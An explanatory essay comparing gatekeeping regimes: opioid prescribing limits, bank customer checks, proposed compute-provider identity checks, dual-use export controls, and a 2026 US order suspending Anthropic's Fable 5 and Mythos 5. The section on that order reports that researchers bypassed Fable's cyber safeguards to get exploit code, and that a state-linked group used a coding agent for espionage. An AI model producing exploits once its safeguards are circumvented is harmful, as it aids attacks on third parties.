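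For *Access to Primary Care Clinics for Patients With Chronic Pain Receiving Opioids*, Lagisetty and colleagues (2019) had callers contact 194 clinics in Michigan on behalf of an invented patient who already took opioids for long-term pain and needed a new doctor. Seventy-nine clinics, or 41 per cent, said they would not prescribe the opioids. This is better evidence of the burden on patients than complaints to a regulator, because the researchers chose the clinics and every clinic heard a similar story. However, the study covers only one state, and a clinic that refused might have relented after meeting a real patient.

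Restrictions higher up the supply chain are even less able to distinguish between patients. *DEA Cuts Oxycodone Supply, But Raises Production of Morphine in Surprise Move* (Anson, 2026) reports that the DEA's 2026 quotas cut oxycodone by over 6 per cent and raised morphine by 10.5 per cent. The agency published the quotas 35 days after the legal deadline, which is meant to give manufacturers time to prepare. Premier (2025), a company that buys supplies for hospitals, had warned that lower quotas could worsen shortages of injectable opioids, which hospitals need for patients with serious pain. Some commenters on the quotas also mentioned the limits that wholesalers place on pharmacies' orders. When a pharmacy reaches its limit, its next patient may go without the drug, even with a valid prescription.

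Many patients kept their doctor but had their dose reduced. In 2016 the CDC published a guideline advising primary care doctors to avoid high opioid doses or justify them carefully. The CDC meant it to inform doctors' judgement, but some insurers, states and clinics turned its thresholds into fixed limits. In 2019 the FDA warned that stopping opioids suddenly in dependent patients had led to severe withdrawal, uncontrolled pain and suicide. The CDC revised its guideline in 2022 and advised against treating it as an inflexible standard.

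The largest risks appear to come from changing the treatment of long-term opioid patients. Agnoli and colleagues (2021), in *Association of Dose Tapering With Overdose or Mental Health Crisis Among Patients Prescribed Long-term Opioids*, studied 113,618 patients on stable, fairly high doses. After a dose reduction of at least 15 per cent, patients had 9.3 overdose or withdrawal episodes per 100 person-years (equivalent to 100 patients followed for one year each), compared with 5.5 among patients without a reduction. Mental health crises were more than twice as frequent, at 7.6 compared with 3.3.

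These figures adjust for many differences between patients, but doctors did not choose at random whose dose to reduce. They may have reduced a patient's dose because the patient was already drinking heavily or running out of pills early, and that patient might have overdosed anyway. A study of US veterans by Oliva and colleagues (2020) found a similar pattern for stopping treatment altogether. The increase in deaths from overdose or suicide was greatest among those who had taken opioids longest, as one would expect if withdrawal itself causes some of the harm.

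In a trial of 240 veterans with long-term back, hip or knee pain, Krebs and colleagues (2018) found that opioids worked no better over a year than other painkillers. Some of the prescriptions that triplicate forms prevented may therefore have been little loss to patients. This reasoning applies to patients starting treatment, since someone who has taken oxycodone for ten years can't go back and start with something else. Alpert and colleagues did not estimate how much pain relief people in the triplicate states went without, so their figures don't show whether the forms were worthwhile.

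## Banks and the duty to know the customer

A bank is a conscripted private gatekeeper, a firm that must police its own customers or face punishment. It must find out who they are, monitor how they use their accounts and secretly tell the government when something looks wrong, and it pays most of the cost of doing so. A doctor who prescribes oxycodone, by contrast, doesn't have to keep watching what the patient does with the pills.

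Banks' duty to know their customers is meant to stop money laundering (disguising where criminal money came from) and the financing of terrorism. In the United States, it comes mainly from the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, which the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury agency, helps enforce. Most other countries have similar laws. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) attributes this consistency to the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 countries founded in 1989. The task force sets international standards and publishes lists of countries that fall short.

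### From opening an account to closing it

Suppose a furniture importer wants to open a business account at an American bank. The bank first confirms that the company exists and records its details. It then has to identify the company's beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it.

FinCEN's *CDD Rule Consolidated FAQs* (2026) defines a company's beneficial owners as everyone who owns at least 25 per cent of it, directly or through other companies, plus one person who runs it. A company therefore has between one and five beneficial owners. The bank collects each person's name, date of birth, address and government identification number.

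Indirect ownership has to be calculated. In an example based on FinCEN's, two holding companies each own half of the importer. Allan owns 60 per cent of the first and Betty owns the other 40 per cent. Betty, Carl and Diane each own a third of the second.

Betty's share = (40% × 50%) + (33⅓% × 50%) = 36⅔%

The bank must identify Betty and Allan, whose share is 30 per cent. Carl and Diane have 16⅔ per cent each, so the bank doesn't have to ask about either of them unless that person runs the company. If five partners had 20 per cent each, all of them would fall below the threshold, and the bank would need only the name of a manager.

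FinCEN tells companies to name their real owners and not "nominees" or "straw men". But a careful liar can get through this step, because the bank may rely on what the company's representative says unless it knows of facts that cast doubt on that account, and it may accept a photocopy of an absent owner's passport.

Next, the bank assesses risk by working out what the account is for and what normal activity would look like. It might expect the importer to pay the same few factories every month and to handle little cash. If the bank considers a customer high-risk, it asks more questions and watches the account more closely.

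Once the account is open, software compares transactions with preset scenarios, and staff look into the alerts. Most alerts concern innocent customers. The bank must also report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, whether or not they seem suspicious. Some people split a large deposit into several smaller ones to avoid the report, which is called structuring and is itself a crime.

If staff can't find an innocent explanation for unusual activity, the bank files a suspicious activity report with FinCEN, even if it has no proof of a crime. Mondaq's *FinCEN and Banking Regulators Issue New FAQs on Suspicious Activity Reports* gives the deadline as 30 days after the bank detects the relevant facts, or 60 if it can't identify a suspect. Investigators can then search the reports for names and accounts.

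The bank may also close the account, but a report doesn't oblige it to. Investigators sometimes prefer an account to stay open so they can see where the money goes.

### Why the bank can't tell the customer

A bank may not tell the importer that it has filed a report, or reveal anything that would show one exists. The *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers* (2026), issued by FinCEN and four other financial regulators, gives three reasons: disclosure could alert a suspect, discourage banks from reporting, and endanger the people who file.

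The secrecy covers the report but not the facts behind it, so the bank can ask where an $80,000 deposit came from, or tell the importer that it is closing the account because it suspects fraud. The regulators accept that a customer who knows the rules might guess that a report exists. They issued the statement in September 2026 after commenters asked them to clarify what banks could say during a fraud investigation.

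Even when a bank talks openly with a customer, the customer has no way to contest a suspicious activity report. By contrast, a pharmacy facing the loss of its DEA registration can see the agency's case and respond to it. If an importer's deposit came from selling a van and the bank never asked about it, the report may stay in FinCEN's database without that explanation.

### Seven thousand requests for an anonymous company

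These checks are of little use if a criminal can hide behind a shell company, which exists legally and can hold a bank account but has no real business. Under international standards, firms that set up companies for clients should also identify those clients. *Results from the First International Field Experiment on Corporate Transparency* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2014) describes a test of whether they do.

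In the Global Anticorruption Blog's *Global Shell Games* (2014), Sharman explains how researchers and their assistants posed as customers, using 21 invented identities. They sent more than 7,400 emails to over 3,700 firms in 182 countries, asking for companies that nobody could trace to their owners. Some of the customers looked harmless, while others resembled corrupt officials or people financing terrorism. The researchers also varied the emails, for instance by mentioning international law or offering to pay extra.

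According to the team's report, *Global Shell Games*, firms did not ask for proper identification in 48 per cent of replies, and in 22 per cent they did not ask for any identity documents. Offering a premium made firms less likely to comply, while mentioning international law had no significant effect overall. Fewer firms replied when the customer looked like a corruption risk, but those that did were less likely to follow the rules than with an ordinary customer.

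*Anonymous shell companies* (Allred, Findley and colleagues, 2017) reports that firms in the rich countries of the OECD complied significantly less than firms in developing countries or tax havens, the reverse of what most people would expect. Firms in tax havens also responded when an email invoked international law. A likely explanation for the gap is that rich countries had spent years pressing the havens to license and inspect these firms, while many of their own firms, particularly in the United States, faced much less supervision.

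This experiment, like the calls to Michigan clinics on behalf of an invented pain patient, is stronger evidence than a count of criminals caught. But it is limited because a firm that was lax in its first email might still have asked for a passport before taking payment, and because the main experiment took place in 2011 and 2012.

A criminal can also keep asking. If each reply has an independent 22 per cent chance of requiring no documents, someone who receives *n* replies will find at least one such firm with this probability:

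1 − 0.78<sup>n</sup>

The chance is 71 per cent with five replies and 92 per cent with ten. Improving the average firm helps less than one might hope if a few careless ones stay in business.

### How much criminal money the system stops

In 2011 the UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that authorities seized or froze much less than 1 per cent of laundered money, probably about 0.2 per cent. *Anti-money laundering* (Pol, 2020) estimates that authorities recover about $3 billion of the $3 trillion that criminals make each year, or 0.1 per cent, and that banks and other businesses spend more than $300 billion on compliance, or about $100 for every dollar recovered.

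Nobody knows precisely how much money is laundered each year, and Pol himself says that the data are poor. The UN puts it between $800 billion and $2 trillion, a range repeated in Standard Chartered's *How to Effectively Tackle Financial Crime in 2020* (2020). The $3 billion seized is less than 0.4 per cent of even the low end of that range.

Defenders of the system reply that seizures are the wrong measure. A drug dealer who keeps cash in a garage to avoid a bank's questions can't use it as easily, and one who pays a professional launderer gives up part of the profit. A bank's report may also help detectives identify an accomplice or convict a fraudster who has already spent the money. Pol's ratio measures the benefit of the rules only by the money seized, so it leaves out these effects.

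Some evidence suggests that customers notice the controls. Banks largely ignored the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting requirements until 1985, when the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty. Egan and Heim describe a sharp rise in reporting afterwards, and more evasive behaviour by customers. People wouldn't bother to evade a rule that made no difference to them, but their evasion may have succeeded.

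Pol's better argument is that after 30 years the people who run the system still had no measure of how much crime it prevents. Judge and Kashyap (2024), in *Anti-Money Laundering*, agree that effectiveness is hard to measure but find the regime expensive and apparently far from effective. The seizure figures don't show that the rules fail to deter crime, but with costs in the hundreds of billions, it is reasonable to ask defenders for evidence that the rules do deter it.

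### TD Bank

On October 10, 2024, TD Bank, the tenth largest bank in the United States, pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder money and to break the Bank Secrecy Act. The bank had been warned in 2013, when FinCEN fined it $37.5 million for failing to report suspicious transactions in a Florida fraud, and another regulator imposed a penalty of the same size.

IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024) reports that the bank's executives insisted on flat budgets even as profits and risks grew. Regulators and the bank's own auditors repeatedly raised concerns about its monitoring, but the bank added no new monitoring scenarios between 2014 and late 2022. From January 2018 to April 2024, it left 92 per cent of its transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion, unmonitored. Most of that was presumably wages, rent and other ordinary payments, so the figure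 is not an estimate of how much money criminals laundered.

Launderers took advantage of this. One network moved more than $470 million through the bank, largely by depositing large amounts of cash in other people's accounts. Its operators gave bank employees gift cards worth more than $57,000, or about 12 cents for every $1,000 laundered. In another scheme, five employees supplied dozens of cash cards that launderers used to withdraw money in Colombia. More than $5 billion also passed through accounts that the bank had already decided to close.

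The Justice Department's penalties against TD Bank came to almost $1.9 billion, and FinCEN imposed a record $1.3 billion. Regulators credited some payments against others, and ABC News' *TD Bank to pay $3 billion in historic money-laundering settlement* put the total at about $3 billion. The bank also had to accept independent monitors and a limit on its assets, according to White & Case's *Lessons Learned from DOJ’s First Money Laundering Plea*. A cap on growth may worry a bank more than a fine, because the bank can't treat the cap as a cost of doing business.

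The punishment was severe but slow, as it was for the drug wholesalers that failed to report suspicious opioid orders. TD saved money for about ten years by underfunding its checks. Its employees called the bank an "easy target" in internal messages, which suggests they thought launderers would find other banks harder to use. This is modest evidence that other banks' checks have some effect, but the launderers needed only one bank with weak checks.

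### Costs, needless reports and closed accounts

Financial institutions spent an estimated $40.7 billion on financial crime compliance in the United States in 2022, and $274.1 billion worldwide. Egan and Heim take these figures from LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance products and so has an interest in the subject. The 2024 federal budget allocated $229 million to FinCEN. Even if the industry estimate is twice the true figure, American firms spend nearly 90 times FinCEN's budget on compliance.

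A regulator can punish a bank for failing to file a report, but a needless report does the bank little harm. Cautious compliance officers therefore report doubtful cases, and investigators have to find the useful reports among the defensive ones. RUSI's *The Global Anti-Financial Crime System is Broken* criticizes the persistence of financial crime even as reporting increases. The number of reports is a poor measure of success because fear of a fine can raise it as easily as better detection can.

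In October 2025 American regulators confirmed that banks don't have to document a decision not to file a suspicious activity report, although earlier guidance had encouraged it. This removes one incentive for defensive paperwork and saves staff time, but leaves inspectors less to examine if the decision turns out to be wrong.

De-risking does more damage to customers. A bank that de-risks closes or refuses whole classes of accounts, such as those of money-transfer firms or charities that work in war zones, instead of judging each customer separately. In 2013 Barclays moved to close the accounts of many money-transfer firms, including Dahabshiil, which many Somalis abroad relied on to send money to their families.

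A bank can drop a group of customers without believing that most of them are criminals. Suppose, with invented figures, that a small money-transfer firm earns its bank $20,000 a year and the extra checks cost $15,000. If the account also has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of leading to a $10 million penalty, the expected penalty is $10,000 a year. The bank would then lose an average of $5,000 a year by keeping a customer that is almost certainly honest.

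When a bank decides whether to keep a money-transfer firm's account, it doesn't factor in the family that could no longer receive money, or the senders who will turn to cash couriers, who don't file reports. Larger fines would make banks like TD take their duties more seriously, but would also give them more reason to close such accounts.

In 2026, US regulators finalised rules that forbid three banking regulators from pressuring banks to drop customers because of their political or religious views, or solely because a lawful but politically unpopular business might harm a bank's reputation. The rules restrain only regulators, so a bank can still drop a money-transfer firm because the checks cost too much.

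### The United States loosens its rules and Europe centralises

Congress tried to deal with anonymous American shell companies by requiring businesses to report their owners to FinCEN. In March 2025 FinCEN exempted US companies, and in August 2026 it made the exemption permanent. The US Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* presents this as relief for millions of law-abiding business owners. FinCEN will also delete the information Americans already reported. Some foreign companies registered in the United States must still report their foreign owners.

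Twenty states and the District of Columbia sued in October, according to Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule*. They argue that FinCEN in effect rewrote the law by exempting nearly every company Congress meant to cover, and they also challenge the planned deletion.

Banks still have to ask companies who owns them, but less often. Since February 2026 they have been able to ask only when a company opens its first account, and again if they learn something that casts doubt on the information or if their own risk procedures call for it. On November 17 FinCEN proposed to make this permanent, as Newsroom America's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Strengthen Customer Due Diligence Requirements* (2026) reports. WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) adds that the proposal also deals with owners'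 immigration status.

A broader proposal from April 2026 would let banks move resources from low-risk customers to high-risk ones. It would also require federal bank regulators to consult FinCEN before taking certain enforcement actions. Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) reports that the Federal Reserve proposed matching rules in July, under which it would concentrate on "significant or systemic" failures instead of isolated or technical ones. TD's failures would clearly qualify. The change might reduce defensive reporting if banks come to believe regulators will forgive honest mistakes.

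Regulators still punish banks and brokers, and still ask for more information where they see a particular threat. In August 2026 FinCEN fined UBS Financial Services $125 million, its largest penalty against a broker-dealer under the Bank Secrecy Act. Money-services businesses in parts of Texas and New Mexico must now report cash transactions of $1,000 or more, a tenth of the usual threshold.

Under laws the European Union adopted in 2024, the same customer checks are due to apply directly in every member state from July 2027. A new Anti-Money Laundering Authority in Frankfurt began work in July 2025 and is due to directly supervise about 40 high-risk financial firms from 2028. EU countries also keep central registers of company owners, so a European bank can compare a customer's answer about who owns a company with an official record, although that record may also be wrong.

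### Extending the duty to computing power

Egan and Heim proposed in 2023 that the US government impose similar duties on companies that rent out computing power. They worried that a foreign military or reckless developer could train a dangerous AI model on rented American chips without anyone checking its identity. A provider would have to identify very large customers and their beneficial owners, record what they wanted the computing for, and report those that matched a high-risk profile. The government could then order the provider to cut those customers off.

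The duty would begin at a threshold based on the total number of calculations a customer used. Providers already bill by chip and by hour, so they could estimate this without looking at the customer's code or data:

total calculations = chips × seconds of use × calculations per second per chip

Suppose a developer uses 10,000 chips for 90 days, and each chip performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful calculations a second. The total is about 3.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. If the threshold were 2 × 10<sup>25</sup>, a provider that supplied all of this computing would have to carry out the checks. If the developer divided the work equally among four providers, each would supply 39 per cent of the threshold. Egan and Heim suggest early warnings at 50 and 80 per cent, but none of the four would reach either level.

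Splitting a training run among several compute providers to stay below the threshold resembles structuring, in which bank customers split cash transactions to avoid reporting requirements. Egan and Heim think the difficulty of training a model across separate data centres would discourage this, and they want providers to share information about customers, though competition law could hinder such sharing. They also warn that developers may learn to train equally capable models with fewer calculations, so the government would have to keep reviewing the threshold.

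A customer's purpose is harder to check than the amount of computing it uses. A customer can claim to be running a chatbot while training a new model, and some cloud services technically prevent the provider from seeing the customer's data. Egan and Heim hope that the way the chips are connected will help indicate what they are being used for. Their scheme would also miss specialised models that could help someone design a chemical weapon but take little computing to train.

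In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a broader identity check, which would have required American cloud companies to verify all their foreign customers and report any who were training large AI models that could assist cyberattacks. The department had not finalised the rule when President Biden left office a year later. President Trump then revoked the 2023 executive order behind the AI reporting requirement, but not the order from his own first term that called for the identity checks. Egan and Heim note that cloud companies may already look into their largest customers, but mainly to make sure those customers can pay.

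## Export licences that depend on destination and end use

The Commerce Department, which proposed identity checks on cloud customers, also controls American exports of dual-use goods, software and technology. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) grants export licences tied to an item's destination and end use. A machine may need a licence for export to a factory in one country but not in another, and BIS may refuse the licence if the buyer makes missiles.

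### How an exporter finds out whether it needs a licence

Suppose an American company makes corrosion-resistant pumps. Ordinary chemical plants use them to move harsh liquids, but a plant making nerve agents could use them too. The company checks whether the pump is on the Commerce Control List, which describes items by technical features such as the material that touches the liquid. Each entry gives the reasons for control, and a chart shows which countries each reason applies to. A listed pump can go to Germany without a licence but needs one to go to Egypt.

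The company must then check the buyer against the Entity List, which names foreign companies, institutes and people that the government considers a risk. It must also consider the end use, because even a pump that isn't on the control list needs a licence if the company knows that the buyer will use it to make chemical weapons. This rule resembles the general purpose criterion for chemicals, but it depends on what the exporter knows.

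The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can still license sales to companies on the Entity List, so how much the list restricts sales depends heavily on who is deciding. According to BIS's *Annual Report to Congress*, the Biden administration granted more than 2,100 such licences, mostly for the Chinese companies Huawei and SMIC. In the last three quarters of 2025, BIS granted 16.

A listed company can also buy through a subsidiary that isn't listed. In September 2025 BIS extended the restrictions to any firm at least 50 per cent owned by a listed one, but suspended the change in November after industry objected (JD Supra, *Export Controls & Sanctions*). The suspension was to last until November 9, 2026 (Federal Register, 2025). The rule would still not cover a firm that is 49 per cent owned by a listed company, whereas an American bank has to identify anyone who owns 25 per cent of a business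 customer.

If the pump company needs a licence, it tells BIS who will receive the pump and what it will be used for. It may also have to supply an end-user statement, in which the buyer describes the intended use and promises not to pass the pump on without permission. For many licensed exports to China worth more than $50,000, the statement has to come from China's commerce ministry. A dishonest buyer can sign a false statement, but officials can visit the address it lists and check whether the buyer kept the promise. In a post-shipment check, an American official goes to the factory to see whether the pump is there.

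Technology can also reach a foreigner without leaving the country. If the pump company shows controlled design drawings to an Iranian engineer in Ohio, the law treats this as an export to Iran, called a deemed export. Permanent residents and refugees are exempt. The rule covers know-how and source code, so the engineer can normally operate a finished pump without a licence. This distinction between using a product and learning how to make it became important later, in the dispute over AI models.

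BIS can also write to a single company telling it that certain exports need a licence, even if the published rules don't require one. Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter. Nvidia received one in August 2022 requiring licences to sell its best AI chips to China, about six weeks before BIS published a general rule. A private letter is quick and doesn't alert foreign buyers in advance. But competitors and customers can't read it, and nobody outside the government has a chance to point out mistakes before it is sent.

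### Licences, checks and penalties in 2025

Most of these figures come from the Bureau's annual report, which uses calendar years for some measures and fiscal years, ending in September, for others.

| Measure | Period | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Licence applications processed | Calendar 2025 | About 30,500 |
| Average processing time | Calendar 2025 | 62 days |
| Checks on foreign buyers | Fiscal 2025 | 1,840 in 73 countries |
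| Criminal convictions | Fiscal 2025 | 65 people and companies |
| Civil penalties | Calendar 2025 | $108 million |
| Criminal fines, forfeitures and restitution | Calendar 2025 | $216 million |

BIS now takes longer to process licence applications. Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* (2026) reports that BIS processed nearly 38,000 applications in fiscal 2023, taking 38 days on average, and approved 85 per cent. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls* (2026) attributes recent delays partly to staff turnover and the 2025 government shutdown. But the average had already reached 60 days in 2024, so most of the slowdown came before 2025.

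The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lost experienced staff in 2025 but reported a "major ramp-up" in enforcement personnel in 2026. Its *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) requested $239 million for defence-related work, including enforcement and licence reviews, for fiscal year 2026, roughly double the 2024 amount.

Only 54 of the 1,840 checks took place before shipment. The other 1,786, made after shipment, amount to about one for every 17 licence applications, and many exports need no application. In the State Department's separate programme for military goods, fewer than a third of the checks closed in fiscal 2025 were unfavourable, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements*. Officials there concentrate on transactions that look risky, so this share can't be applied to exports in general.

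Total penalties rose from about $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, but 88 per cent of the civil penalties came from one case, in which Cadence Design Systems paid $95 million for supplying chip-design software and hardware to listed parties in China. Indictments rose less, from 112 to 162, and are probably a better guide to how much enforcement increased.

David Peters, the official in charge of export enforcement, considers the penalties too weak. Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls, Bigger Fines, Tougher Enforcement* gives the maximum civil fine as about $374,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction. Suppose a company makes a 20 per cent profit on illegal sales worth *V*, and its chance of being caught and fined the maximum is *p*. Leaving aside prison and export bans, the sales pay off on average if:

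0.2*V* > *p* × 2*V*, or *p* < 10%

With so few checks, some companies might reasonably expect better odds than that.

### The 2013 controls on intrusion software

Dual-use controls work poorly if other countries sell what one country refuses to export. The United States therefore coordinates its lists with other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states. The members agree on what to control, but each writes its own rules and makes its own licensing decisions.

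In December 2013, after reports that repressive governments were using European spyware against dissidents, the Wassenaar Arrangement added controls related to "intrusion software". The term covers software designed to evade a device's monitoring or defeat its protections, and then take data or make a program run someone else's instructions. The controls applied to the systems used to create, deliver or operate intrusion software, and to the technology for developing it. They did not apply to the software itself, so a traveller with an infected laptop needed no licence.

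Security researchers recognised their own work in that last category. To prove that a flaw is dangerous, a researcher often writes a program that exploits it and sends the software's maker an explanation. Spyware companies use the same knowledge. A technical description can't easily separate security research from spyware development, because the difference lies in who receives the information and how they use it.

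The first American draft, which BIS published in May 2015, would have required a licence for every destination except Canada. BIS would normally have refused licences for tools with certain capabilities, such as the ability to exploit flaws unknown to the software's maker. Under the deemed export rule, a company might have needed a licence before an American employee could explain a flaw to an Indian colleague in the same office. Google warned that it might have to apply for thousands of licences. BIS received more than 260 comments, most of them critical.

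Other members had already adopted the controls. In September 2015 HP withdrew from a contest in Japan that paid researchers for finding flaws in phones, because it was unclear what Japan's rules legally required. A vague control can thus be a burden even before any licence is refused.

BIS abandoned its draft, and the United States resumed negotiations. In December 2017 the Wassenaar members exempted technology exchanged to disclose a flaw or respond to a cyber incident. The American rule, which took effect in March 2022, allows most exports without a licence but still requires one for embargoed countries and for many government customers in countries such as China and Russia. The main fix, which took more than eight years, was to make the rule take account of an export's purpose and recipient.

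There is little evidence on how much the controls restrained spyware. In 2016, after a leak exposed Hacking Team's customers, Italy withdrew the company's general permission to export outside the EU. In 2023 German prosecutors charged four former managers of FinFisher with selling spyware to Turkey without a licence. But an export licence protects people abroad only as far as the government issuing it wants to protect them. Israel's defence ministry licensed the Israeli company NSO Group to sell its Pegasus spyware to governments, including some that used it against journalists.

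### Nineteen days without Fable and Mythos

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the general public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners. They share one underlying model, but Fable has much stronger safeguards against cyber misuse. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how Amazon researchers then bypassed some of Fable's safeguards. Using their method, they got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw.

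On June 12, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, including foreigners living in the United States and its foreign employees. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company failed to comply.

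Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone that day. A billing address can suggest where a customer lives, but it doesn't reliably distinguish a Canadian living in Ohio from an American. Business accounts are even harder to check, because the developer may not know which employees are using them. If Anthropic had blocked only users who appeared to be abroad, it would have cut off Americans on holiday and still broken the order.

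Allies also lost access, including the UK's AI Security Institute, which had been testing the models, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Legion LegalTech, a Californian company that makes software for lawyers, had built its platform on Fable, and its developers included Canadians working from Canada. On June 23 it sued the US government, calling the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential".

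On June 26, Lutnick lifted the licence requirement for Mythos for organisations on an approved list. The exemption also covered those organisations' foreign employees and Anthropic's own (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*). The requirement for Fable remained. Mythos had fewer safeguards than Fable but came back first, probably because the government could name everyone who would get it.

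Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable to users worldwide on July 1. The wider group of Glasswing partners, including those abroad, still had to wait for Mythos. In a letter described by DW, Lutnick cited Anthropic's agreement to detect and address security risks proactively as one reason for lifting the controls. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to important new models so that officials could test them before release.

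By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon researchers' method in more than 99 per cent of cases. The filter also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary coding, so some of the burden continued after the order ended.

### Whether the danger justified the order

Lutnick acted because officials feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). In September 2025 Anthropic had already detected a group, which it attributed to the Chinese state, using its coding agent to spy on about 30 organisations. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that the agent did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. The June models were far more capable, and someone had just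 shown that Fable's safeguards could fail.

Anthropic replied that the failure was minor. Every model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the one exploit demonstration. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argues that recalling models over such narrow bypasses would halt nearly all new releases. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but researchers at the government's AI testing centre later agreed that both the old and new safeguards on Fable were extremely strong.

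*Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) traces the dispute to a disagreement over when a government should restrict a model. Anthropic's argument depends on the premise that a government should restrict a model only if it adds materially to what an adversary can already do. A government could instead restrict any model with a sensitive capability, whatever else is available. Hoefer takes the case for this broader approach seriously, since nobody can take a capability back once it has spread, and proof that it is new may come too late. But the broader approach could cover nearly every advanced model, and because it is easier to administer, officials may drift towards it without deliberately choosing it.

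Even on Anthropic's test, the answer depends on how much of Mythos's ability an attacker could have reached. The flaws in the Amazon report were within reach of weaker models, which lacked the full abilities of Mythos. In July 2026, British and American government testers compared Kimi K3, a new Chinese open-weight model, with the best closed models running without their safeguards. Across 41 software flaws, the closed models achieved the most severe kind of exploit an average of 20 times, and Kimi K3 never did. A bypass that unlocked all of that ability would have given a foreign intelligence service more than it could get by downloading a model. Nobody has published evidence that the Amazon researchers' method unlocked that much.

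The stronger criticism is about how the government decided. Lutnick's letter did not explain the evidence, and Anthropic had received only a verbal account of the suspected bypass. A 19-day shutdown is a minor disruption if it prevents a serious attack, but a major one if a phone call and a software fix would have been enough. The public record doesn't show why the government couldn't first have given Anthropic a few days to repair the filter.

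Woodward and Rogoyski worry about the longer-term effect on allies, who learned that the United States could withdraw access within days. They recommend that other countries negotiate guarantees of access and keep open-weight models as a hedge. Governments would then be substituting other models for those the United States can withdraw, which would leave it with less control than before.

### Whether using a model is an export

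The encryption disputes of the 1990s showed that export law can cover code as well as physical goods. But Fable is a hosted model, so foreign customers can use it without receiving its code.

BIS advised in January 2009, and reaffirmed in 2014, that renting out computing power through the cloud was not subject to the export regulations. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS also held that a foreigner could use a program on an American server without this being an export, as long as the person couldn't download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology. The Iranian engineer in Ohio can operate the pump for much the same reason.

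Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds in Lutnick's letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The export regulations also let BIS require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence users in countries including China and Russia.

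Both grounds help explain why the government might want to require a licence, but neither plainly makes a conversation with a model an export. Mayer Brown adds that Commerce had never treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The law defines technology as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, and Lutnick did not identify such an item.

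A narrower theory is that some of the models' replies are themselves exports. Technology for developing intrusion software is still on the control list, so detailed instructions for writing it might count as an export when they reach a foreign user. Mayer Brown also thinks BIS may have been concerned about the models' offensive outputs. This theory fits the older opinions better, but it wouldn't explain why a Canadian needed a licence to have Fable draft legal documents.

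The order's worldwide scope was also new, since the military intelligence rule names particular countries. A practical argument for this scope is that a rule limited to Russia would be easy to evade, because a Russian officer can open an account through a company in Dubai. But the same argument could justify a worldwide licence requirement for almost any online service.

In a letter of June 18, members of Congress asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 Act requires before it identifies an emerging technology (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and none was required, according to S&P Global (2026). His answer is easier to defend if the order relied on the military intelligence rule rather than the power over emerging technologies.

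No court has resolved any of this. Legion argued that the order exceeded the government's legal authority, but dropped its lawsuit after Anthropic restored access. Its lawyer, Diana Shutzer, said the case was about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process", as quoted in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Any future lawsuit would also face an early obstacle, because the 2018 Act exempts most export decisions from the usual court review of agency decisions.

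### The remote access bill and the November rule

The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS explicit power to control remote use of items already under its rules. The House passed it 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The Senate had not yet acted on it in late June. Its supporters mainly want to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips they aren't allowed to buy.

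The bill's sponsor, Mike Lawler, has said the existing rules for physical exports don't apply to remote access. Critics of the June order cite the bill as evidence that Commerce lacked the power it claimed. The bill supports their case but doesn't prove it, because legislators sometimes pass a law to confirm a power an agency may already have.

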